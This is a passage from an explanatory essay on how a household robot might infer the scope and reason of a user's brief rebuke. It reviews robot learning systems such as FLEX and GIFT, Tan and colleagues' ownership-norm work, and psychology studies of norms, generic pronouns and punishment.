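The second row would be right if all the silences had one cause, such as Ana facing a deadline that week and deciding to put up with whatever the robot did. Three silences would then be no more evidence than one. The third row better fits someone who wears headphones and rarely looks up. A robot that assumed the first row when the third was true would almost rule out the wide rule on very weak evidence, and would go on carrying guests' drinks over Ana's laptop.

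Silence works a little like the size principle, but its effect depends on the number of violations Ana saw and let pass, not the number of vessels in the cupboard. It also provides no evidence about cases that haven't come up. In this example, it doesn't favor either of the two narrower rules, because the robot has never carried another of Ana's mugs over the laptop.

After the rebuke, the robot is likely to get less of this evidence. If it plays safe and carries nothing over the laptop, Ana has no chance to let anything pass, and the robot never finds out that it could have taken the empty plates that way. A robot that starts with the narrowest rule will keep testing the boundary, but it does so by carrying drinks over a laptop. (Which of these errors costs more is a separate question.)

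### Starting wide and adding conditions

*That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (Tan, Brawer and Scassellati, 2019) describes a system that starts with broad rules. It runs on Baxter, a two-armed robot, and learns which objects the robot may pick up, collect or throw away. Each rule names an action and a list of conditions, as in "forbid throwing away if anyone owns it". The robot assumes it may do anything no rule forbids.

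When someone forbids an action on a particular object, the system starts with a rule that forbids that action on every object. It then tries adding conditions, such as the object's owner, colour or location, and looks for the version that still covers the new case but forbids the fewest acts recorded as allowed. If the record contains no allowed acts, the starting rule has no known errors, so adding conditions can't reduce them. When someone allows an act that a rule forbids, the system looks for a part of the rule that covers that act and as few known violations as possible, and removes that part.

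Suppose Ana's robot used this method for the action "carry over the laptop" and had nothing on record. After "don't do that", it would carry nothing over the laptop. If Ana later told it that her empty mug was fine, the robot would look for a condition true of the empty mug but not the half-full one, find "empty", and exempt empty objects, leaving a ban on carrying anything that holds liquid. One permission would be enough because the two mugs differed in only one respect. If she had allowed a guest's empty glass instead, the robot could have exempted empty things, things that aren't mugs or things that aren't Ana's, and all three exemptions would have scored equally well.

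When a person states a rule in words, the system instead starts with that rule and can add conditions to it, but never removes any. Tan and colleagues justify this with Grice's maxims of quantity and relevance. Someone who says "Don't touch my stuff!" may mean only while they are using it, because people leave out what the context makes clear. The speaker almost never means "don't touch anyone's stuff", because they would have said so.

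The first of these assumptions seems safer than the second. People who rebuke someone in a hurry often name the item in front of them rather than the category they care about. If Ana said "Don't carry my mug over the laptop", she would probably be just as unhappy to see a guest's glass carried over it. A robot that never widened a stated rule would need a separate rebuke for the glass, and then perhaps another for a vase.

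Tan and colleagues also consider a rebuke that is very close to Ana's. A cleaning robot picks up a mug that nobody seems to be using, and someone says, "Don't, that's Casey's!" They find three pieces of information in this sentence:

- The mug belongs to Casey.
- The robot must not pick up this mug.
- The robot must not pick it up because it belongs to Casey, which makes it a case of a general rule.

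"Don't do that" contains only the second. The third is what allows a robot to generalize from one rebuke, since it states which of the mug's many properties matters. When the speaker gives no reason, this system has to find the condition by comparing objects that people have allowed and forbidden. (A language model could suggest a reason instead.)

An unexpected rebuke without a reason can also be explained in two ways. Suppose the robot knows not to throw away things that belong to somebody, and a person stops it from throwing away a cup it thought had no owner. Either the cup has an owner, or there is a rule the robot hasn't learned. Ideally, the system would weigh the two explanations together using Bayes' rule, but Tan and colleagues had no principled way to choose priors for the rules, so they used a cut-off. If more than 10% of the verdicts people have given conflict with the robot's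 current rules, it looks for a new rule. Otherwise, it keeps its rules and revises its belief about who owns the cup.

With this cut-off, the lesson the robot takes from the same rebuke depends on how many verdicts it has already received. If the rebuke is one of the first five, a single conflict makes up at least 20% of the verdicts so far, and the robot looks for a new rule. If it is the twentieth, a single conflict makes up only 5%, and the robot decides that the cup has an owner. Trusting a rule more the longer it has worked is sensible, but the 10% cut-off is arbitrary.

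### How well the ownership robot learned

The main tests used a simulation with 20 coloured blocks. Three people owned five blocks each, and the other five had no owner. The robot had to learn three rules: not to throw away anything that somebody owned, not to pick up anything belonging to the second person, and not to collect anything red. For each action, a simulated teacher gave feedback on all, half or a quarter of the blocks, telling the robot whether the action was allowed on each one. The table gives averages over 100 trials. Accuracy is the share of the robot's verdicts that were correct, and F1 combines the share of its bans that were correct with the share of the true bans that it found.

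| Blocks with a verdict | Accuracy, owners known | F1, owners known | Accuracy, owners uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.889 |
| 50% | 0.945 | 0.875 | 0.842 |
| 25% | 0.787 | 0.523 | 0.761 |

(The paper's table gives the middle share as 50%, while its description of the method says 75%.)

A robot that learned nothing and assumed everything was allowed would have an accuracy of 0.583. With verdicts on a quarter of the blocks (five for each action), the learning robot did better, but its F1 score was low because it had trouble identifying the bans. The rules it found often meant something quite different from the true ones, because many rules fit so few examples. Ana's rebuke is a single verdict, without a list of allowed acts.

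In a second test, the robot had to throw away or collect every block the rules didn't protect, and the teacher corrected each mistake. When throwing blocks away, it made an average of 6.32 mistakes, compared with 15 for a robot that assumed everything was allowed. When collecting them, it made 6.30, compared with 8.75 for the other robot.

The comparison with 15 mistakes is less impressive than it looks, because 15 of the 20 blocks had owners, which made assuming that everything was allowed about the worst policy. A robot that refused to throw anything away would have made only five mistakes, one for each block without an owner, which is fewer than the robot that learned. It would also have been useless, so the number of mistakes is a poor guide to which robot someone would want in their house.

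The teacher in this test was also more helpful than Ana. It corrected the robot for failing to act as well as for acting wrongly, so the robot always found out when its rule was too wide. When ownership mattered, the teacher named the true owner. When the robot needed no correction, it stored its own prediction as a confirmed example. That is reasonable with a teacher who reacts to every mistake. With Ana, the robot would be assuming that she objects to every violation, so if she failed to notice one glass of water, it would record that as permission.

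### Sparing the other red objects

Tan and colleagues also filmed the real robot. In the first scene, a user asks the robot to clear the workspace, and it starts to throw away a red object. The user says, "No Baxter, that's mine!" The robot then finishes clearing without touching the other red objects.

The robot made two separate generalizations. It learned a rule about the user's belongings from the user's words. It then predicted what else the user owned, using a statistical model based on each object's position, its colour and how recently each person had handled it. It left the other red objects alone because it correctly predicted that the user owned them, not because it had learned a rule against throwing away red things.

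The rule is sensible, but the prediction could easily have gone wrong. In the simulations, colour was unrelated to ownership, and the robot had to learn to ignore it. If the workspace had contained one red object belonging to the user and several red wrappers, a robot that relied on colour would have left the wrappers where they were. The user might conclude that the robot was disobedient or broken, without realising that one rebuke had caused this behaviour. At Ana's desk, a robot could make the same mistake with a row of identical white mugs, most of which belong to the office kitchen.

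Keeping the rule separate from the facts makes such a mistake easier to repair, because Ana can say "those aren't mine" without changing the rule. In the second scene, a new user tells the robot to throw away an object that it believes belongs to the first user. It refuses and apologises. The new user then claims to be its only owner, and the robot throws the object away. So the robot can revise its beliefs about ownership immediately, but it also believes whoever spoke last.

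The third scene shows the search for conditions. The robot already knows who owns each block. After a person forbids it to pick up three owned blocks and allows it to pick up an unowned one, it infers that it must not pick up owned blocks. The demonstration is clean, but the inference took four verdicts, one of them a permission.

### Acts that nobody has mentioned

Tan and colleagues assume that anything is allowed unless a rule forbids it. In *Moral Learning in the Open Society*, Gaus and Nichols (2017) call this assumption natural liberty. They call the opposite assumption, that anything is forbidden unless a rule allows it, residual prohibition. They ran a series of learning experiments, each with 49 to 188 participants, to find out which assumption people infer.

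People who learned prohibitions tended to infer that anything else was allowed, while those who learned permissions tended to infer that anything else was forbidden. The first tendency was more consistent. In the first two studies, the inferences of people who had learned permissions did not differ significantly from chance. People who learned a mixture of both kinds of rule leaned somewhat towards inferring that whatever was not forbidden was allowed.

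This may not settle the matter for Ana's robot, even though a rebuke is a prohibition, because the participants' explanations suggest that they were reasoning about a teacher who had set out the rules for them. One wrote that "if the Green barn was off limits, there would be a rule specifying that". In *Rational rules*, Nichols also treats the principle of liberty as something people learn, and according to May, he explains it by how teachers choose what to say. People can reasonably expect a teacher who mentions one forbidden barn to mention the other.

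Ana has not set out any rules. She objected to one thing the robot happened to do in front of her. The robot has never tried carrying a vase of flowers over the laptop, so her silence about that is no evidence that she would allow it. Her silence about the guest's glass is different because she had three chances to object.

Gaus and Nichols also argue that natural liberty is the better principle for a society to adopt, because it leaves people free to explore new circumstances. This partly applies to a household, where a robot that needed permission for every new object would be exhausting to live with and would rarely discover a better way to do anything. But the argument is about societies, where many people try different things and learn from one another's results. Ana has only one laptop, and whatever the robot learned by ruining it wouldn't make up for her loss.

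Her instructions before the robot started work may matter as much as the rebuke. If she told it to clear the desk, "don't do that" is an exception to a broad permission, and the robot can carry on with the plates and the notebooks. If she said it could take the plates and the mugs, she gave it a short list of permissions, and people who learn rules in that form tend to assume that everything else is forbidden. The robot should then leave her notebooks where they are, even though she has never objected to its moving them.

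## Using language models to infer the reason for a correction

If Ana had explained her objection, the robot wouldn't need most of the examples. Suppose she said that a spill would ruin her laptop. The robot could then infer that it shouldn't carry a glass of water over her tablet and that an empty mug is harmless, though she mentioned neither.

Other reasons would also explain the rebuke but forbid largely different actions. If the arm was blocking her view of the screen, the empty mug is as bad as the full one, and the glass is fine as long as she isn't using the tablet. If she was afraid of getting hot coffee on her hands, the robot may carry cold water over the laptop but mustn't carry tea over her hands while she writes in a notebook.

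A reason also covers cases that a list of conditions misses. The rule "no liquid over the laptop" allows the robot to stand a full vase on a wobbly pile of books beside the laptop, but a worry about spills would rule that out. The worry also suggests how to treat the sealed flask, about which Ana may never have formed an opinion.

Ana gave no reason, so the robot has to guess one. Language models are well suited to this because they learn from text in which many people worry about coffee near keyboards. Since 2023, several groups of roboticists have built systems that use such guesses. In most of these systems, the person says more than "don't do that" or also shows the robot a better path.

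### How FLEX edits the robot's features

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, the October 2026 paper on FLEX, uses the correction "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" as its main example. The robot tracks its distance from an irrelevant bowl but has no feature for the laptop. FLEX repairs the feature list with three operations: ADD, GENERALIZE and MASK.

ADD gives the language model the task, a description of the scene, the earlier corrections and the new one. The model first judges whether the existing features explain the new correction. Here they don't, so it proposes one new feature, the distance to the laptop. In a second query, it writes code to measure this distance.

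GENERALIZE prompts the model to state the purpose of the correction in at most two sentences, for example that the user wants to protect electronic devices from spills. The model then selects the features this purpose applies to and gives them broader names, using only properties listed in the scene description. In the coffee scene, the laptop's listed properties are "laptop", "rectangular", "metal" and "electronic", and only "electronic" fits the purpose. The new code measures the distance to everything with that property, so the robot now avoids the phone as well.

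MASK checks each feature in turn to see whether the robot still needs it. The bowl gets a 0, and FLEX removes it.

The order matters because each operation works on what the previous one produced. If GENERALIZE ran before ADD, there would be no laptop feature to broaden, and the robot would protect only the laptop. MASK runs last so that it evaluates the features in their final form. If it ran before GENERALIZE, it might discard an old feature for the phone as irrelevant to a complaint about a laptop. In any other order, FLEX would have to repeat some of the operations.

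Since FLEX uses corrections only to find features, it sets the weights θ from demonstrations, in which someone shows the robot good paths. It assumes that people choose a path τ with a probability that rises exponentially with its score:

p(τ | θ) ∝ exp(θ · Φ(τ))

If Ana said "stay even further away from the laptop", FLEX would ignore "even further". After a rebuke with no demonstration, it might identify the right feature but would have no new evidence about its weight.

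Broadening a feature can also weaken it. The sample code in FLEX's prompts averages a feature over all matching objects. The robot described earlier loses 2 points for every metre it carries liquid above the laptop, so it takes a detour that loses an extra 0.4 points. If the feature also covers a phone elsewhere on the desk, averaging halves the penalty for crossing the laptop from 0.6 to 0.3, and the robot goes straight over the keyboard again. New demonstrations could correct the weight, or the code could add the penalties instead of averaging them.

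### How well FLEX did

The first tests used a nine-by-nine grid. In one version, the robot had to avoid a hot stove and kettle but could ignore a fridge. In the other, it had to avoid lava and a swamp but could ignore a meadow. Each of seven scenarios began with a faulty list of features and a correction such as "Don't burn yourself on the stove." The scores run from 0 for the worst possible path to 1 for the best.

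FLEX was compared with three other methods. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, 2024) introduced the first, ALGAE, which only adds features. The second starts with an exhaustive list of features and only removes them. The third has the language model rewrite the whole list at once.

| Edits needed | Only adds (ALGAE) | Only removes | One open query | FLEX |
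|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Generalize | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Mask | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Add and generalize | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Add and mask | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Mask and generalize | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| All three | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.99 |

Two of these rivals had little chance of doing well. ALGAE can only add features, not broaden them, so its 0.59 on generalizing largely follows from the design of the test. It can't remove features either, yet it scored 0.95 where only masking was needed, presumably because the demonstrations gave the irrelevant feature a small weight. The open query is a fairer comparison because it could make any edit. Its scores ranged from 0.64 on the simplest scenario to 0.99 on a harder one, which is good evidence for splitting the job into steps.

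In a separate check of 105 trials for each operation, ADD made the wrong edit 8.6% of the time, GENERALIZE 5.7% and MASK 3.8%. If these errors were independent, about one correction in six would lead to at least one wrong edit. The high scores suggest that many wrong edits barely change the robot's path, at least on a small grid.

The next tests used a simulated robot arm and a series of five corrections, with the objects on the table changing between them. In the coffee version, the user first sees only a bowl and mistakenly tells the robot to go near it. A laptop appears, and the user says not to spill on it. The user then tells the robot to ignore the bowl when it is in the way. Next, a phone appears so close to the laptop that avoiding one means avoiding the other, and the user is satisfied. Finally, the laptop goes away, and the user has to mention the phone.

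The fourth stage would mislead Ana as well. She would see the robot keep her coffee away from both devices and have no reason to object, even if the robot had no rule about the phone. The robot therefore couldn't learn from her approval which rule was right.

Two other versions involved a lit candle near flammable objects and a bowling ball near fragile ones. On average across all three, FLEX learned the user's preference after one or two corrections and kept performing well. The rival methods got worse with more corrections, because they collected irrelevant features and fitted them too closely to the latest scene.

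Twelve people, five of whom had little or no experience with robots, then typed their own corrections. Each person used FLEX, ALGAE and the method that only removes features. The robot arm was simulated because some of the rival methods produced erratic movements, and participants could replay the path they were supposed to teach. They rated FLEX significantly higher than ALGAE for performing the task, understanding their intent and not changing things it had already got right. Between FLEX and the method that only removes features, only the difference in understanding was clearly significant. Participants didn't find FLEX significantly easier to use than either rival.

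The researchers later combined these corrections with expert demonstrations on a real robot arm, and FLEX again learned the intended preference. So people's own wording seems to work, but the researchers chose the preferences.

### Inferring the reason from two paths

FLEX depends on someone mentioning the laptop or some other clue to the reason. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) instead infers the reason by comparing paths that a person prefers with the robot's default paths. A language model uses the changes in named features along each path to list three possible motives in order of likelihood. If the mug gets close to the laptop on the default path but stays away from it on the preferred one, the model might infer that the person wants to keep liquids away from electronics.

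A second query turns these motives into a yes-or-no question about objects, such as "is this a fruit?" In a third, the model matches every new object to one from training that plays the same role, or labels it a "distractor" if it plays none. The robot then scores a new path ξ′ with the reward function R that it already has:

R̃(ξ′) = R(f(ξ′))

Here f is the substitution. If the robot learned from a coffee mug and a laptop, it can treat a glass of water as the mug and a tablet as the laptop, so it avoids the tablet without new training. An empty mug should become a distractor, as long as the scene description includes the fact that it's empty.

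Ana's rebuke gives the robot only the bad path, but if she accepts the next path it tries, that path can serve as the preferred one.

Amin and colleagues tested GIFT on a simulated robot arm with more than 50 objects that weren't used in training. The tasks were carrying a mug without endangering things that water damages, sweeping paper away from a spill, packing a backpack, and putting things in a drawer. The person might want art supplies or reading material in the backpack, and valuables or electronics in the drawer. The main measure was the win rate, the share of pairs of paths for which the method correctly predicted which one the person would prefer.

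Amin and colleagues report win rates 20% above the next best method for the backpack and drawer, and 7% above it for the mug and the spill. The other methods matched objects by appearance or by the similarity of their descriptions, or prompted the language model without the inferred motive. The gain may be smaller for the mug because the danger is fairly obvious from the objects. Whether a novel belongs in the backpack, however, depends on what the person is packing for.

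They also counted two kinds of matching error. In a false positive, the method treats an irrelevant object as relevant, such as matching a toothbrush to the paintbrush from training. In a false negative, it misses a relevant object, such as modelling clay when the person is packing art supplies. In a rule learned from a rebuke, false positives would cause over-generalization and false negatives would cause under-generalization. GIFT had low rates of both errors on objects chosen for their misleading names, misleading appearance or ambiguous purpose. The methods based on appearance or descriptions made many errors, even when the researchers used the correct answers to set the methods' thresholds.

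Without the motive, the same language model had a high rate of false negatives because it often failed to recognise which objects mattered. The two versions differed in little else, so this comparison is the most direct evidence in these studies that a reason helps to set the scope of a rule.

Amin and colleagues also derive a limit on how far the substitution can distort a path's score. The error is at most L Σ(1 − K), summed over the path, where L is a constant and K is the similarity between an object's role and that of its substitute. The language model assigns K, which in GIFT is always 0 or 1. If the model matches a cork coaster to the laptop, K is 1 and the formula gives an error of zero. The guarantee therefore holds only if the objects that the model matches really are equivalent to Ana.

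### Which decisions the model makes

Language models have taken different parts of the job in other systems, as the table shows.

| System | What the language model decides | What it leaves to data |
|---|---|---|
| DROC | Whether a correction concerns the plan or a movement, what to remember, and when to reuse it | Visual similarity helps to choose a relevant past case |
| ALGAE | Which features are missing | Weights, from demonstrations |
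| Masked IRL | Which parts of the scene matter, and what a vague command refers to | The reward, from demonstrations |
| QuickLAP | Which features matter, how much to change their weights, and how confident to be | The rest of the change, from a physical correction |
| GIFT | The motive, and which known object each new one corresponds to | The reward for known objects, from demonstrations |
| FLEX | Which features to add, broaden or remove | Weights, from demonstrations |

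DROC is the oldest of these. In one example from *Distilling and Retrieving Generalizable Knowledge for Robot Manipulation via Language Corrections* (Zha, Cui and colleagues, 2023), a one-armed robot picks up a pair of scissors before opening the drawer they belong in. After the user corrects it, the language model stores the general lesson that the robot can hold only one thing at a time, for use in other tasks. If the user instead said that the gripper was slightly too far left, the model would store a better gripper position for that drawer's handle.

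Zha and colleagues counted how many further corrections DROC needed on a related task. DROC needed none when common sense was enough to extend the lesson, and an average of 0.5 when the lesson was a user's preference, such as keeping stationery in the white drawer. A version that only reused old plans needed an average of 1.5 and 1, respectively. These averages come from a handful of tasks with three trials each.

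ALGAE alternates between two steps. A language model proposes a feature that could explain what a person did, and ALGAE then fits that feature's weight to demonstrations. According to Peng, ALGAE can detect a missing feature without the person's help. However, it cannot discard a bad guess, which is one of the gaps that FLEX fills.

*Masked IRL* is especially relevant to Ana because its tests include commands almost as vague as hers. Given "Stay away" and a demonstration, the language model compares the demonstrated path with the shortest one and infers what the person was avoiding. It then marks which of the 19 numbers describing the scene are relevant. During training, the system randomly changes the numbers marked irrelevant and penalizes the reward function if its score changes as a result. This works better than deleting those numbers, because the demonstrations can still correct the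 model's mistakes about which numbers matter.

The vague commands left out either the object ("Stay close") or the relation ("Table"). The model's suggestions included the right meaning 76.4% of the time. There were three objects and two relations, so random guessing would have been right a little over 40% of the time. With the vague command alone, the model found 91% of the relevant numbers, but only 53% of the numbers it marked were relevant. After it clarified the command, it found 88% of the relevant numbers, and 71% of the numbers it marked were relevant.

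When a command is vague, the model tends to include too much, which makes the robot sensitive to things the person doesn't care about. Clarifying the command also improved the reward that the robot learned. But that result somewhat overstates the benefit, because the researchers trained on the most accurate of five rounds of clarification, and Ana's robot would get only one round.

QuickLAP combines words with a physical correction. As described earlier, a push that lowers the mug may also move it towards the laptop, and the robot can't tell which change Ana wanted. Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, use her words to decide. For each feature i, the language model suggests a change μ in the weight and a confidence in that change. The update is

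θᵢ′ = θᵢ + (σᵢ² ΔΦᵢ + μᵢ) / (Λᵢσᵢ² + 1)

ΔΦ is the change in the feature caused by the push, and the weights are rewards. The term σ² is close to zero when the model is confident and large when it isn't. Λ is large for features the model rates as irrelevant, which keeps their weights almost fixed.

Suppose Ana pushes the mug down and says "keep it low". Her push lowers it by 0.8 and accidentally brings it 0.3 closer to the laptop. The language model outputs a change of −1 to the height weight. The weight falls by about 1 if the model's confidence is very high, by about 0.8 if it has no confidence, and by 0.9 at σ² = 1. The push alone would have changed the laptop weight by 0.3, but that weight changes by only about 0.003 if the model marks it as irrelevant and Λ is 100.

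In simulations, words alone worked about as well as words and pushes together, although the language model still saw what the push had done. When 15 non-experts taught a simulated car, the combination did significantly better than either alone. They said things like "move to the right lane", which didn't correspond to any of the car's features. One participant told the car to stay away from an obstacle while steering it towards the obstacle, and the combined method avoided learning the wrong lesson. Abi Nader and colleagues didn't test the method on speech without a physical correction, which is all that Ana provides.

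Their robot also took about three to six seconds to process each correction, including recording and transcribing the speech. They expect that faster models could reduce this to less than a second. Until then, a robot at Ana's desk should move the mug away from the laptop before working out the reason for the correction.

### When the obvious reason is wrong

Suppose Ana objected because the mug was her grandmother's and the robot was holding it too high. A language model would probably still infer that she was worried about a spill. The robot would then be careful with coffee but would still carry the empty mug at shoulder height over a stone floor, where it could break if dropped.

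*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* reports this limit. Its language model handles widely shared preferences easily but fails on personal or counterintuitive ones. FLEX and GIFT both used GPT-4o, an old model by late 2026. A newer one would probably make fewer mistakes about electronics, but it would still need to be told about Ana's grandmother.

A wrong guess does less damage if the robot also assigns some probability to other reasons. Suppose it gives the spill a probability of 95% and the grandmother's mug 1%. It then carries the empty mug high over the floor, and Ana objects again. If that objection has a 2% chance under the first reason and an 80% chance under the second, the odds are now 0.019 to 0.008, so the spill still leads by more than two to one. After another such objection, the grandmother's mug leads by about 17 to 1.

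FLEX doesn't keep probabilities of this kind, because it asks the language model for a single set of features. Its prompts include earlier corrections, so a second objection could still change the model's answer, but the system has no rule for how many objections that should take.

Even the right reason can be stated too broadly or too narrowly. "Protect the laptop", "protect electronics" and "protect anything that water would damage" all explain Ana's objection, but the first doesn't cover the phone, and only the third covers her paper notebooks. Amin and colleagues warn that language models vary unpredictably in how abstract a motive they infer, which leads to wrong matches. GIFT prompts the model to name categories instead of particular objects, which would be wrong if Ana cared only about this laptop, because it held a week of unsaved work.

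GIFT also can't abstain when it is unsure, and Amin and colleagues haven't calibrated its confidence. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, describes a method in which the language model lists possible hidden preferences, chooses the most likely one, and can ask the person if it is uncertain. For Ana's robot, asking "Are you worried about a spill?" would be better than asking about each feature, because a "yes" would answer the question for both the glass and the empty mug.

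### Did the tests favour common sense?

To some extent, a robot could pass the FLEX tests without inferring the right reason for a correction. The users wanted to keep coffee away from electronics, candles away from flammable things and bowling balls away from fragile ones, which are the preferences a language model would be most likely to guess. The scene descriptions also already contained a word for the coffee category. In the sample description of the coffee scene, "metal" would have worked just as well, since it applied to the laptop and the phone but not to the wooden bowl, so a robot that had completely misunderstood the reason could have taken the same path. The kitchen grid was stricter, because "appliance" would have wrongly included the fridge.

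The tabletop tests were also unlikely to reveal over-generalization, because the objects that the user didn't mind were a wooden bowl, a fork and a napkin, all well outside the forbidden category. None of the tasks included an old calculator that the user was happy to risk. If one had, FLEX would probably have protected the calculator too, and might have scored lower.

The backpack and drawer tasks were a harder test for GIFT, because common sense alone can't reveal which of two motives a person has. But both motives were ordinary, and the researchers supplied clear text labels for the objects, which a robot relying on its camera might not have.

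Common sense helped least with the vague commands in *Masked IRL*. Three of the six preferences were for the robot to stay close to the table, the laptop or the person, and few people would expect someone to want coffee kept close to a laptop. The model had to infer such preferences from the demonstration. Its 76.4% is probably a better guide to how a language model handles an unusual preference than FLEX's near-perfect scores, although Ana's robot would have no demonstration.

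A more demanding study would ask people to use their own household rules and would include objects that belong to the obvious category but don't matter to them. It could also measure how often people rebuke a robot for reasons that others wouldn't guess, which none of these studies did. If such reasons are rare, a language model's first guess will usually be right for Ana, but if they are common, her robot will often make mistakes such as protecting electronics when she was worried about a mug.

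## Norm, preference or one-off order, and whom it binds

Even if the robot has guessed correctly that Ana was worried about a spill, it still has to decide whether she gave a one-off order, expressed a preference or enforced a norm. An order would lapse, so the robot could carry coffee over her laptop next week. A preference would last, but it wouldn't protect the laptop of a visitor who doesn't mind the risk. A norm would protect the visitor's laptop too, and might also bind the visitor.

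*Young children conform more to norms than to preferences* separates two aspects of a norm. A norm has generality if it applies to every member of a group, and force if members want others to follow it and are willing to enforce it. Ana's rebuke is evidence of force but not of generality. A child may likewise not know whether everyone expects a clean room or only her mother likes one. She has to tidy up either way because her mother has authority over her, and Ana has similar authority over her robot.

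### Pronouns and "not now"

Ana could make her meaning clearer through her choice of pronoun. "I don't like that" points to a preference, while "we don't do that" points to a rule of her household or office. "You don't carry drinks over laptops" sounds like a rule for everyone, because "you" can mean people in general, which linguists call generic "you".

The psychologists Ariana Orvell, Ethan Kross and Susan Gelman studied this use of "you" in 2017. They asked some people "What should you do with hammers?" and others "What do you like to do with hammers?" According to Smithsonian Magazine, about 50% of answers to the first question contained generic "you", compared with under 10% of answers to the second. The word "should" may itself prompt general answers, but a separate experiment, described in Popular Science's *Why we say “you” even when we mean “I”*, avoided this problem by asking everyone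 the same questions, such as "What do you do on a rainy day?" Participants were first told to think either about what people should do or about what they themselves like. They again used generic "you" more when thinking about norms.

If people used generic "you" in rebukes as they did in the answers about hammers, hearing it would multiply the odds of a norm over a preference by at least five. A robot that had assigned a preference twice the probability of a norm would then assign the norm at least 2.5 times the probability of the preference.

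That factor varies a great deal, however. Salvador, Orvell and colleagues (2022), in *How Spanish speakers express norms using generic person markers*, put the same kind of question to 838 Spanish speakers across two studies. In one study, 13% to 19% of answers about norms referred to people in general, compared with 6% to 8% of answers about preferences, a ratio of about 2.3. In the other, the researchers left the pronoun "you" out of the questions, as Spanish allows. Both kinds of answer became much more general, and the ratio fell to about 1.4. (Salvador and colleagues also give a rate of about 35% for English speakers in the 2017 research, lower than the magazine's 50%. The two figures may come from different experiments.)

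Spanish speakers used "we" about as often for preferences as for norms. This may be because the questions addressed them as "you", so this result isn't good evidence that "we don't do that" would be uninformative at Ana's desk.

Listeners treat generic pronouns as a sign of a norm. *What “you” and “we” say about me* (Orvell, Gelman and Kross, 2022) describes studies in which adults had to work out the right way to do things in an imaginary foreign land. They were more likely to choose a custom when a speaker said "You order your food with your eyes lowered" than when the speaker said "I". In *Learning the rules of the game* (Orvell, Elli and colleagues, 2022), 146 children aged 4 to 9 also favoured actions described with generic "you" or "we", especially when they heard those descriptions first.

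However, listeners aren't always swayed most by the phrases speakers use to express norms. Spanish speakers almost never used the formal "you" for norms, but as listeners they chose the behaviour described with it 61% of the time (chance was 50%). They chose the behaviour described with the informal "you", which they did use for norms, 55% of the time, too close to 50% to distinguish from chance. To interpret Ana, a robot needs data on how often people use a phrase when they mean a norm, rather than on how persuasive the phrase is.

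"You" is also ambiguous when the listener is a robot. "You don't do that" could mean that nobody does that, or that this robot mustn't. Salvador and colleagues suggest that English speakers take a stressed "you" to mean the person addressed. If Ana says "*You* don't do that", she may mean that the job is somebody else's.

These experiments compare norms only with preferences, so they provide no figures for one-off orders. "Not now" limits a ban in time, and by Grice's maxim of quantity it suggests that the robot may do the same thing later. But "now" can stand for a recurring condition. If Ana means "not while I'm working", the ban will apply again tomorrow morning. The robot could wait until she closes the laptop and ask, "Is it all right now?"

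### A rebuke as evidence about the speaker

"Don't do that" contains no personal pronoun, so the robot has to consider who said it and how to infer whom it binds. Ho and colleagues had already argued that people use rewards and punishments to send messages. In *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) asked how people expect others to respond to such messages. In their first experiment, people expected harmless punishments that communicated something to work as well as harmful ones. The researchers conclude that people interpret punishment as a signal whose message can differ sharply from its value as an incentive.

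A rebuke is an extreme case because it leaves the robot no worse off, even when Ana raises her voice. The robot may learn from her tone that the act was serious, or that she is in a bad mood.

Radkani and Shaxe (2023), in *What people learn from punishment*, tested whether people use an authority's response to judge both the act and the authority at once. A hundred American adults read five stories about invented societies, in which someone did something unfamiliar and an authority could ignore it, punish it mildly or punish it harshly. Some stories described the authority as either legitimate or illegitimate. Others described the act as common and harmless, rare and annoying, or very rare and seriously harmful. Participants rated the wrongness of the act and the authority's concern for justice on scales from 1 to 7, before learning what the authority did and after each possible response.

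People rated an unfamiliar act about 1.7 points more wrong when a legitimate authority punished it than when the authority did not. The difference was only 0.8 points when the authority was illegitimate, and about 0.5 when people already believed the act was harmless. Punishment also changed how much people thought the authority cared about justice. Punishing a seriously harmful act rather than ignoring it raised that rating by 2.4 points, while punishing a harmless act lowered it by 1.2.

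Radkani and Saxe explain this with a model of how an authority chooses a response, p. Leaving out a scaling constant, the value of a response is

U(p) = α_justice × U_justice(p) + α_target × U_target(p)

U_justice is highest when the severity of the punishment matches the wrongness of the act, and U_target falls as the punishment hurts the target more. The two α terms are how much the authority cares about justice and about the target. Authorities usually choose the response with the higher value, but not always. The observer then applies Bayes' rule to wrongness and motives together:

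P(wrongness, α | p) ∝ P(p | wrongness, α) × P(wrongness, α)

As a simplified example, suppose Ana snaps at the robot. Its action was either serious or trivial, and Ana is either fair or irritable. She would snap at something serious with probability 0.8 in either mood. She would snap at something trivial with probability 0.1 if she is fair and 0.6 if she is irritable. These numbers are invented.

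| Robot's beliefs before she snaps | Chance it was serious, afterwards | Chance Ana is fair, afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 50% serious, 80% fair | 80% | 72% |
| 50% serious, 20% fair | 62% | 14% |
| 5% serious, 80% fair | 17% | 47% |

In the last row, the robot is nearly sure that it did nothing serious, so the outburst mainly lowers its opinion of Ana. This is sensible if the robot understands the situation, but a robot that doesn't know coffee damages keyboards will dismiss a justified warning as bad temper. When a person knows more about the object than the robot does, the robot should be especially slow to conclude that she is unreasonable.

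*What people learn from punishment: A cognitive model*, a later, larger study, found much the same pattern. Punishment shifted judgments of wrongness by 1.28 points when the authority cared about justice, and by about 0.7 when it didn't. In MIT's *Learning from punishment*, participants also rated how selfish the authority was and whether it was biased for or against the person punished. These motives matter for Ana's robot because a selfish objection is better evidence of a preference than of a norm.

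In the preprint of the later study, which reports three experiments with 1,254 participants, people's initial beliefs about authorities varied with how authoritarian their own views were. The model predicts that people who start with different beliefs can disagree even more after seeing the same punishment. Similarly, a household robot that starts out distrusting a speaker could take each sharp rebuke as further evidence of a bad motive and learn little about what it did wrong.

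All these participants judged people who punished other people. Radkani and Saxe also chose authorities who had little to lose personally by punishing. Ana differs from those authorities because the laptop is hers.

### When somebody else objects

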